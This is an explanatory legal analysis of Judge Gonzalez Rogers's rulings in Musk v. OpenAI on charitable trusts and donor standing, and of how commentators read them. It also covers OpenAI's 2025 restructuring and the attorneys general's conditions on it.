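# How legal commentators read Judge Gonzalez Rogers's rulings on OpenAI's nonprofit commitments

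## The lawsuit and the law that protects charitable assets

In August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was one of its largest early donors. He also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft, a major investor. The complaint grew to twenty-six claims, many of which the judge dismissed. The most important claim for nonprofit law is breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a duty, enforceable in court, to use specific property for a stated charitable purpose. Musk argued that OpenAI took his money under such a duty and broke it by becoming a closed, profit-making business.

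The case went to Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, an appointee of Barack Obama according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, who had earlier heard Epic Games' suit against Apple. Three of her rulings bear on nonprofit law:

- **March 4, 2025:** She refused Musk a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops conduct before trial.
- **January 15, 2026:** She denied OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without trial, and so sent the charitable-trust claim to trial.
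- **May 18, 2026:** She adopted the jury's finding that Musk had sued too late, and dismissed the claims.

KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* noted that the jury was only advisory, so the judge could have rejected its findings.

### What the founders put in writing

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit corporation headquartered in California. Its founders filed its certificate of incorporation in December 2015, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted the main clauses in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Northern District of California, 2025). Under these clauses, the corporation had only charitable or educational purposes and did not exist "for the private gain of any person." Its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and it would "seek to open source" that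 technology for the public benefit "when applicable."

These commitments differ in strength. The ban on private gain is unconditional, but the commitment to open source, meaning the free release of code for others to use and change, is qualified by "seek to" and "when applicable". None of the quoted clauses forbids the nonprofit from owning a for-profit business.

In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate's statement of purpose. The new purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity." The amendment also removed the reference to open source and said the corporation would "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit. Both versions appear in OpenAI's (2025) October motion for summary judgment. Critics of OpenAI's later plans also found support in the new wording. Not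 For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that the charity's mission is to make sure such an AI benefits everyone, not to build it.

OpenAI's application for tax exemption was more explicit than the certificate. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported that OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service in the application that it did not plan any role in developing commercial products, had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities, and intended to make its research freely available.

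The private emails support both sides. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." But in its April counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) quoted him advising that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. It also quoted a January 2016 exchange in which Musk agreed to co-founder Ilya Sutskever's proposal that OpenAI become less open as its work advanced.

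### Musk's gifts

Musk's cash reached OpenAI indirectly. Before OpenAI had its tax exemption, Musk gave through YC.org, a nonprofit linked to Altman's startup accelerator, Y Combinator. YC.org acted as a fiscal sponsor, taking in tax-deductible donations and granting the money to a project that did not yet qualify for them. Musk later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that no party could point to an occasion when an intermediary failed to send the money on as Musk directed. But Musk had formally parted with the money before OpenAI received it, and OpenAI's lawyers emphasized this.

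In the same order, the judge put the gifts at approximately $38 million. Musk gave $5 million a quarter over 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Without the rent, the total is about $25 million, or about five quarterly payments. Musk stopped the quarterly payments in 2017 but kept paying rent after leaving the board in February 2018. He also gave Tesla cars, which went to four employees.

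In her March 2025 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers referred to Musk's "undisputed $44+ million donations." That figure matches Musk's pleadings. His August 2024 complaint, excerpted in HackerNoon's *OpenAI's Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*, claimed $44,811,795. *Musk Doubles Down After OpenAI Drops For-Profit Transition* (Koenig, 2025) reported that the amended complaint of May 2025 still claimed nearly $45 million. But at trial Musk testified to roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

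The judge did not explain the change in either order. The cars cannot account for it, since Musk's lawyers valued them at $248,295 and the gap is close to $7 million. A likely inference is that the first number came from the pleadings, when nobody was contesting it, and the second from payment records the parties later exchanged.

OpenAI took in about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, so Musk gave roughly 29 percent of the total on the lower figure and 34 percent on the higher. Both figures are far below the $1 billion that OpenAI says he pledged. They are also below the $100 million that he claimed in a 2023 post, which Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* mentioned. The exact sum has little bearing on whether a trust existed, but it mattered for damages because an economist hired by Musk's side scaled the original gifts up to OpenAI's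 $500 billion valuation and arrived at as much as $109 billion, as Drew reported in *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk; An xAI Hiring Spree*.

### The for-profit arm of 2019

By 2017 the founders agreed that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, but they disagreed over who would control a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the board and to be chief executive, and later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused both proposals.

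On March 11, 2019, a year after Musk had left the board, OpenAI announced a subsidiary called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. A witness for OpenAI put the cap at "north of $250 billion," an amount that had to be met before the nonprofit shared in the rest. The nonprofit then moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July in return for rights to profits of up to $20 billion, and committed another $10 billion in January 2023.

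Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk's only recorded response was to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap or the transfer of assets.

The transfer raises a question under charity law because donors had funded the research with tax-deductible gifts, and the results were now held by a company that owed part of its profits to private investors. A charity may lawfully put its assets into a business, so the transfer was not necessarily unlawful. Its legality depends largely on what the nonprofit received in exchange and on what terms, if any, came with the gifts. In October 2025 OpenAI made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit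 alongside shareholders' interests, with the nonprofit as part-owner.

### How the law ties property to a purpose

A charity has no owners. Its directors control its assets but may use them only for the purposes stated in its governing documents. The California Supreme Court held in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) that all assets of a purely charitable corporation are held in charitable trust, because the corporation has declared its purposes in its articles of incorporation.

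OpenAI's lawyers cited that case in their motion for summary judgment. They argued that if every dollar in a charity already carries this duty, a donor who gives in reliance on the charter adds nothing to the duty and has no trust of his own to enforce. OpenAI therefore disputed whether Musk's gifts had created a further trust on his terms, but did not deny that its purposes bound its assets.

To show that a charitable trust exists in California, a plaintiff needs three things: a settlor (the person whose gift creates the trust) who showed an intention to create it, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took this test from a 1999 appeal court decision, *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*.

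Musk's trust claim was weakest on intention. The judge found that, apart from the emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists." Musk conceded at trial that there was no contract and said he had relied on the founding mission and the charter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as testifying, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit." A trust does not need a contract, but without a document the donor has to prove intention from fragmentary evidence.

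The question of trust property was simpler for Musk's financial contributions, though OpenAI's lawyers objected that the money belonged to the intermediaries by the time OpenAI got it. Musk also claimed to have contributed time, expertise and reputation. The lawyers replied that these could not count because California law does not treat knowledge, skill and labor as property that a trust can hold.

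The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, defines charitable purposes broadly. They include the advancement of knowledge and other aims that benefit the community, so AI research for the public easily qualifies. But a gift to a charity creates a separate trust only if its purpose is specific enough. Under the Restatement, a million dollars given to a hospital for general use is an unrestricted gift, which the hospital must spend on its charitable work but which creates no separate trust. The same amount given to support medical research does create one. Musk's gifts are hard to classify because the terms he says he attached, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source, largely repeat what OpenAI was already telling the public about itself. OpenAI also pointed to its tax filings and audited accounts, which listed no donor-restricted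 gifts.

If a charity breaks the condition on a conditional gift, it forfeits the property, which goes back to the donor or the donor's heirs, or to a third party. In the March 2025 order, the judge noted that California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust, and will find a condition only where the donor clearly intended one and the document expressly provides for forfeiture. Musk had no such document, and his lawyers disclaimed any right to get the money back. That disclaimer fits a trust theory, under which the property remains dedicated to the charitable purpose even if someone misuses it. In April 2026, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

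### Who can go to court

A family trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustee misbehaves. A charity exists for the public, or in OpenAI's case for all of humanity, so no particular person has that right. State law instead has the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforce charitable purposes on the public's behalf. Charities that hold assets or do business in California must register with the state's attorney general, with exceptions such as hospitals and schools, according to OpenAI's registration papers (2017). Delaware's attorney general also has oversight because OpenAI incorporated there. Before the October 2025 restructuring, the two offices won 20 concessions from OpenAI in return for not objecting, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

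Donors seldom have standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. A donor has given the property away, usually for a tax deduction, and on the traditional view keeps no legal interest in it. Courts have also wanted to spare charities from endless suits by people who dislike their decisions. California courts have allowed some donors to sue, so Brian Quinn, who teaches corporate law at Boston College, somewhat overstated the rule when he told Fortune (2024) of donors' attempts to recover or redirect their gifts, "All those cases fail." How far the California exception reaches became a central question of the January 2026 ruling.

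The attorney general can also grant a private person "relator" status, which allows that person to sue on the public's behalf. Musk first asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the case as a plaintiff. Bonta had not agreed by November 2024, so Musk's lawyers used a procedural rule for unwilling plaintiffs to name him as a defendant in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024). Musk also applied for relator status, but the attorney general turned him down. In California, only the attorney general, relators and people inside the corporation can bring claims of self-dealing by a charity's directors. Musk was none of these in March 2025, and the judge dismissed his self-dealing claim.

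### The commentators

Rose Chan Loui of UCLA is the specialist in nonprofit law among those who explained the rulings to the public. Many people who follow AI governance know her views from an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses that interview. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor whose background is in corporate and securities law, gave his reading in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

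Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert without "a binding legal contract." Taken literally, that standard is stricter than trust law, which requires a settlor to show an intention rather than a contract.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Obsolete*, interviewed a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers for *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*. The lawyers included Michael Dorff, who runs a business-law institute at UCLA. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, gives an advocate's account of the case. In April 2025 he filed a friend-of-the-court brief for twelve former OpenAI employees, who said the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

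## The March 2025 injunction ruling and the dispute over its meaning

Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business until a trial could decide whether it was lawful. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would lose control of the business and keep a minority stake (ProMarket, 2025). Musk also asked for three other injunctions, two under antitrust law and one against self-dealing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused all four on March 4, 2025, but commentators soon disagreed about whether Musk had really lost. They disagreed about part III.C of her order, the few pages on charitable trust.

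To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff must show that he will probably win, that he will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that fairness favors him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that strength on one point can make up for weakness on another, so a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in his favor and he meets the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest.

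### The emails

Musk offered seven email exchanges from 2015 to 2017, along with his later posts on X, as evidence that he donated on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Most of them show shared aims rather than the terms of a gift. In March 2016, for example, Musk replied "Sounds good" to a message from Brockman about the organization's altruistic goals. In another email, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's legal form, he urged Altman to do whatever it took to hire the best people because he feared that Google's AI company DeepMind would win.

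The closest thing to a stated term is an exchange from September 2017. Musk told his co-founders to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk had already made most of his quarterly payments by then, so the exchange is weak evidence of the terms of those payments. It may be stronger evidence of the terms on which he paid the office rent, which he kept paying until 2020.

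OpenAI's lawyers argued that no evidence showed that Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had solicited the gifts subject to such commitments. The judge disagreed and called the emails "highly suggestive," partly because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk when he seemed upset. But there was no gift document, and OpenAI had evidence implying that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. She concluded that his chance of success was "a toss-up," which is not enough for an injunction.

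Fortune (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had already asked at the February hearing why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that Musk's relationship with Altman at the time was "built on trust."

### The findings that assumed a trust

The judge wrote that the other three parts of the test were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first." If a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She looked to the purposes in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and accepted that the public would benefit from an injunction to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit put those purposes at risk. On fairness, she wrote that the balance would "certainly tip" toward Musk "if a trust was created." She saw nothing unfair in briefly freezing OpenAI's structure, since Altman and Brockman had made "foundational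 commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

Her finding on irreparable harm was broader. Musk's lawyers said the harm came from the abuse of donors' money and tax deductions, and the judge agreed that using "the public's money" to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit does significant and irreparable harm. She introduced this part of the test as "likewise similar" to the others, which suggests that the same condition applied, but her statement about harm is general and does not depend on Musk's emails. It is the order's best support for those who thought she objected to the conversion as such. However, the finding concerns only harm, and she never ruled that OpenAI's plan was illegal. At the end of the order she referred to the potential for harm "if a conversion contrary to law occurred."

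Gonzalez Rogers was concerned about harm to the public. At the February hearing, she had called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk. In a footnote to the order, she added that his consortium's $97.375 billion offer for OpenAI's assets, made six days after the hearing, undermined that claim.

The conditions probably also explain why the flexible version of the test did not help Musk. A toss-up arguably raises "serious questions," but the findings that might have made up for it assumed that a trust existed, which was still in doubt.

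The judge offered a trial in the fall of 2025 on the conversion claim, and possibly the related contract claims, instead of an injunction. She would pause the rest of the case, which she thought unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. By April the parties were instead due to begin a jury trial in spring 2026, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

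She treated the self-dealing claim differently. Musk had brought it on OpenAI's behalf with Shivon Zilis, a former board member. They argued at length that California's statute let them sue as members of the corporation, but the judge ruled that past membership was not enough and dismissed the claim for lack of standing. That may be why some readers thought the charitable-trust ruling was also based on standing.

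### Standing or the existence of a trust

Lovely wrote that the judge essentially said that "if Musk clearly had standing, the injunction would be justified." The former OpenAI employee he interviewed put the chance of winning on the merits, if standing were established, at "definitely over 75%." The former employee reasoned that courts usually decide on the narrowest ground, so a judge who could settle the matter on standing but also discusses the merits is doing so on purpose.

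Commenters on AI safety forums replied that the judge instead doubted whether Musk's dealings with the founders had created a trust at all. An attorney general bringing the same claim would have a good chance of winning if the only problem was that Musk was the wrong plaintiff, but would face the same doubt if it was unclear whether Musk's gifts had created a trust.

The ruling's text better supports the second reading. The judge wrote that the "threshold question of whether a charitable trust was created" remained a toss-up. Separately, in footnote 11, she cited a modern trend in trust law, found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" for purposes of the motion, and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. The test for an injunction also required her to discuss the public interest and fairness.

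Two months later, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she herself restated that the toss-up was over whether OpenAI had made legally binding promises.

Standing and the existence of a trust overlap, since Musk can sue as a settlor only if his gifts created a trust. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, accordingly wrote that without a trust Musk would have no standing. This fairly describes the effect of a finding against him, but it does not support odds of 75 percent. The judge did not estimate how a better-placed plaintiff would fare, and she never analyzed whether the planned conversion would breach a trust.

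Lovely also wrote that Gonzalez Rogers had emphasized the standing of the attorneys general throughout the ruling, but its charitable-trust section does not mention them. The order mentions California's attorney general as a defendant and in the discussion of who may sue for self-dealing. It does not mention Delaware's attorney general.

Grundfest's reading was more cautious and holds up better. In Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction*, he said the judge saw "potential merit in Musk's claim" but needed more evidence. That fits an order that called the question a toss-up and offered an early trial. He also took her to mean that the conversion plan might well have "a serious flaw", which goes a little further than the order, because any flaw she identified depended on the existence of a trust. According to the article, Musk also made practical gains, because he could now obtain OpenAI's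 internal documents and question its executives under oath, and investors would have reason to worry about a future ruling.

Dorff, the UCLA business-law specialist, called the ruling "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to move quickly. He thought OpenAI would also struggle on the merits, since a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. His example was the March of Dimes, which took on a new mission after vaccines had largely eliminated polio. OpenAI's original purpose was not defunct, and in Dorff's view money could not replace its nonprofit's main asset, control of a leading AI company. The judge did not address this charity-law argument.

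Tewari doubted Musk's case for a different reason. She compared a donor without a binding contract to a parent, who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. The judge, however, asked whether the emails amounted to "an actual contract or charitable trust," so a contract was not required. In May she dismissed the claim that the emails formed an express contract but left the trust claim in place. Tewari also asked whether Altman's reply of September 2017 was only an "illusory promise," meaning words that commit the speaker to nothing. That objection is harder to answer, because Altman could express enthusiasm for a structure without promising to keep it.

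### Chan Loui's reading

Two days after the order came out, Chan Loui discussed it with Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*. She called the order "a big deal" legally, though she was not surprised that the judge refused an injunction. Her main point was that the dispute over Musk's emails could distract people from the uncontested fact that California law binds OpenAI's assets to its charitable purpose. She said this duty came from OpenAI's commitments to the public, not from what Musk expected when he donated. To her, the remaining question was "whether he's the right person to pursue it."

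Wiblin then said that the judge had put the standing question at about 50/50, and Chan Loui agreed that the court was analyzing it that way. Both made the same mistake as Lovely. Chan Loui thought the judge was looking for a contract because a California statute lets people with a contractual or property interest in a charity's assets sue over a breach of trust. The judge cited the same statute in footnote 11, but there she accepted Musk as a settlor without first finding a contract.

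Chan Loui's point about the assets does not depend on her reading of footnote 11. If the duty comes from OpenAI's own charter, an attorney general can enforce it without proving anything about Musk's gifts. So Lovely may be right that the attorneys general had a promising case, but for a reason the judge did not give.

She was also skeptical of the tax argument behind the judge's broadest sentence. She said that only the Internal Revenue Service could take a position on Musk's deduction, and that OpenAI had probably gained little from its own exemption, since it was short of cash and its for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on any commercial income. She said "this is all still a matter of state law." Her objection weakens the tax reasoning but does not affect the charitable duty.

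She also saw two sides to the merits. She understood that OpenAI would deny changing its purpose and would argue that it had to develop advanced AI before worse actors did, which took capital it could not raise under nonprofit control. Dorff's argument assumes a change of purpose, so an attorney general would first have to show that there was one.

Wiblin suggested that the judge might have written the order to get the attorneys general's attention, which Chan Loui called "a very plausible reading." She described two other ways to bring in a plaintiff. The attorney general could grant someone relator status, which is rare, or the court could appoint a "special interest party" to protect the charity's assets if the attorney general failed to act. She could also readily imagine the attorneys general stepping in themselves to "negotiate conditions" for a restructuring.

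### The attorneys general and the former employees

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review on October 9, 2024, almost five months before the ruling, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Markup (2025) reported that Meta had urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2024 to stop the conversion, warning that startups might otherwise enjoy nonprofit tax status until they began to make money.

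On April 14, 2025, California denied relator status to Musk and Zilis, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). In a letter quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the state wrote that it appeared that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use," whereas a relator generally has no personal stake. Musk's lawyer replied that the state had misunderstood the February bid, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was. In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). The refusal concerned Musk's role as a representative of the public, and Bonta's own review of OpenAI continued.

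Three days before California's letter, Lessig asked the judge to accept the brief by twelve former OpenAI employees. NBC San Diego quoted its central claim: if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, "that would fundamentally violate its mission." *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) described a declaration by one of the twelve, Todor Markov, who said OpenAI had used its charter, a public statement of its principles, as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. Markov worked for the rival lab Anthropic by then, but he had much of his savings in OpenAI shares and said he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI responded that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

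The brief had no effect on the case. On May 1, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to accept it because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the judge. She was deciding whether Musk's claims, as written, were legally sufficient, and the employees' evidence about the company's culture had little bearing on that.

In April, some of the same people also signed the Not For Private Gain letter, which urged both state attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's control. The signers included Lessig and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Fortune reported.

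On May 5 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to discussions with the two attorneys general, and did not mention the court. Delaware likewise credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The ruling may have given the states more leverage in these talks, but neither OpenAI nor Delaware said so, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

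Chan Loui did not yet endorse the new plan. She told ProMarket that people would need to know more about the governance to judge whether it "truly preserves the nonprofit's purpose." Since the nonprofit would own less than half of the company, she said, it would need outsize voting rights over AI development. She also asked who would choose the two boards and how the nonprofit's directors would stay informed about the company's technical work.

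### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit still controls. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

Neither attorney general sued. Each agreed not to object in return for commitments, which Bonta's office set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two states secured much the same main terms:

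- **Control:** The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Mission:** The company has the same mission as the nonprofit.
- **Safety decisions:** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- **Safety committee:** A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.
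- **Separate directors:** Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.
- **Resources:** The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and staff for its mission.

California's more detailed agreement requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a reduction of its own power to appoint directors. The state may hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

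However, the nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The notice period gives the state time to object but no automatic veto. The agreement does not affect either party's rights in other litigation, so it did not settle Musk's claim.

These terms answer several of Chan Loui's questions. The special shares provide the outsize voting rights she wanted, and the safety chair receives all the information the company's directors regularly get. But neither state's document explains who will choose the nonprofit's directors. Most of them may also sit on the company's board, where they must weigh shareholders' interests except on safety and security matters. California's main safeguard against this conflict is annual training for these directors on their duties to each board.

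Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, which had campaigned against OpenAI's plans, thought the nonprofit's formal powers would make little difference. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory," because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. Before the restructuring, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion about corporate governance in general. According to ProMarket, he found no mechanism that could keep a company to its stated social purpose.

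Weissman's claim overstates the history, because the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, partly over safety, according to ProMarket. But investors objected, employees threatened to resign en masse, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The new terms give the nonprofit clearer legal powers than it had in 2023, but they do not remove the pressure from investors and staff that led to Altman's return.

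## The January 2026 ruling on a donor's right to sue

In October 2025, the month it completed the restructuring, OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment on Musk's remaining claims against it. Its lawyers argued that Musk had no standing to enforce a charitable trust, and that no trust existed because his donations were for OpenAI's general purposes. She rejected both arguments on January 15, 2026.

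At this stage a judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party opposing the motion, here Musk. Gonzalez Rogers decided who may sue as a question of law, but her statements about the facts mean only that Musk had enough evidence for a trial.

### Three authorities on donor standing

In a March 2025 footnote, the judge had accepted that Musk had standing as a settlor. In January 2026 she gave her reasons, beginning with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court case in which three trustees of an osteopathic college sued to stop an alleged breach of charitable trust. Justice Traynor allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a trust to sue alongside the attorney general. He wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but he worried mainly about suits by the general public, not by the few people who run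 a charity. He also remarked that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have an interest in the trust. That remark does not bind later courts, because no donor was suing in *Holt*.

In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA, with the gift to go to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. UCLA accepted the money but did not appoint a qualified person. When the donor sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could do so. The appeal court held that the attorney general's power "does not in this type of case deprive the donor of standing."

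The third authority is section 94 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, published in 2012. It lists the settlor among those who can sue, whereas the previous edition, from 1959, expressly excluded the settlor. The reasons given in its comments are that society should honor donors' reasonable expectations and that charitable trusts need better enforcement.

The judge reasoned that Musk could sue as a settlor because *Holt* had made the second Restatement part of California trust law, and California courts have since turned to the third as its updated version. She added that he had a special interest of the kind *Holt* required. That second ground is not very independent of the first, since it relies largely on a comment to section 94 under which every settlor has a special interest.

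### OpenAI's case against donor standing

OpenAI's lawyers first argued that a federal court applying state law must follow the state's highest court and may not predict changes. The third Restatement's commentary calls settlor standing "a departure" from traditional doctrine, and the lawyers said no California case had endorsed it. The judge relied on a 2022 appeal court decision about Narcotics Anonymous, which did use section 94, but to decide whether potential beneficiaries could sue.

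They also quoted a passage in *Holt* that requires anyone objecting to the use of trust property to be a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a "reversionary interest," meaning a right to get the property back. Musk had disclaimed that right. In 2007, two years after *L.B. Research*, a California appeal court wrote in *Patton v. Sherwood* that it was "well established" that a settlor without a reversionary interest cannot enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI argued that *L.B. Research* fits this rule because the contract in that case took the gift away from UCLA if the university broke the terms, and that the words "in this type of case" confine the decision to such contracts. Two federal trial court decisions in California, from 2016 and April 2025, had read the case the same way.

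The judge had a good answer on *L.B. Research*. The donor in that case had no reversionary interest in the ordinary sense, because the money would have gone to another medical school rather than back to the donor. But the donor did have a written agreement setting out what would happen if UCLA failed to meet the gift's conditions, and Musk had no comparable agreement.

Her answer on the Restatement is weaker. She wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring California courts to adopt it provision by provision. But one of the decisions she quoted says only that courts "may look to" the third Restatement for guidance, which leaves them free to reject a particular change. She did not discuss *Patton* or the two federal decisions. She also wrote that OpenAI had cited no new case law, although one of those decisions came out a month after her first ruling on the point. She may well be right about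 where California law is heading, but the question was more open than she suggested.

She also based standing on the California statute on contractual and property interests that she had cited in March 2025. OpenAI's lawyers objected that the statute's definition of "corporation" excludes nonprofits from other states, and that no court had ever applied the statute to one. The judge replied that California could apply its own law because OpenAI's headquarters, its main activities and the alleged breach were all in the state. She did not address the wording of the definition. If other courts agree with her, a charity that operates in California cannot avoid these suits by incorporating in Delaware.

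### Gifts through a donor-advised fund

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he had not given the money to OpenAI at all. Suppose a donor puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund, which the sponsoring charity then owns. The donor recommends a grant to a hospital for cancer research, the sponsor agrees, and the hospital spends the grant on a parking garage. If the donor had paid the hospital directly and specified the research, the judge's reading of section 94 would let the donor sue. OpenAI's lawyers argued that giving through a fund ends that right, because the donor no longer owns the money when the recipient gets it.

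Their main precedent was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Judges Smith and Bress agreed with the trial court that Philip Pinkert could not sue the sponsor of his donor-advised fund over allegedly excessive fees. He lacked standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which requires federal plaintiffs to have a concrete injury of their own. According to The Tax Adviser, the trial court reasoned that Pinkert had given up title to the assets and control over them for an immediate tax deduction, so what happened to them afterwards could no longer injure him.

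OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's position weaker still because he was suing a charity that the funds had later paid. They said no court had ever allowed such a suit. They argued that if anyone was a settlor, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which owned the money when they passed it on.

The judge held that Musk kept his standing, and distinguished *Pinkert* in three ways:

- **The defendant:** Pinkert sued his fund over its fees. Musk sued the charity that received the grants, for breaking the alleged terms.
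- **The right at stake:** Pinkert had no right to advise on the money that went to fees. Musk did have a right to advise on grants, and the funds followed his advice.
- **The kind of gift:** The trial court in *Pinkert* had itself set *L.B. Research* apart because that donor made a restricted gift and Pinkert had not.

She warned that a contrary rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts." The concern is reasonable because, in the hospital example, only the attorney general or the sponsor could object to the garage, and the sponsor might have little reason to.

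But the judge called Musk the settlor without explaining how he could create a trust over money he no longer owned. Someone has to attach the purpose to the money, and if the sponsor's grant letter to the hospital says "for cancer research," the sponsor looks like the settlor. A donor who instead agrees the purpose privately with the hospital is setting terms for property that belongs to someone else, and Musk's case is of this kind. The judge's third distinction also assumes that he made a restricted gift, which the parties disputed.

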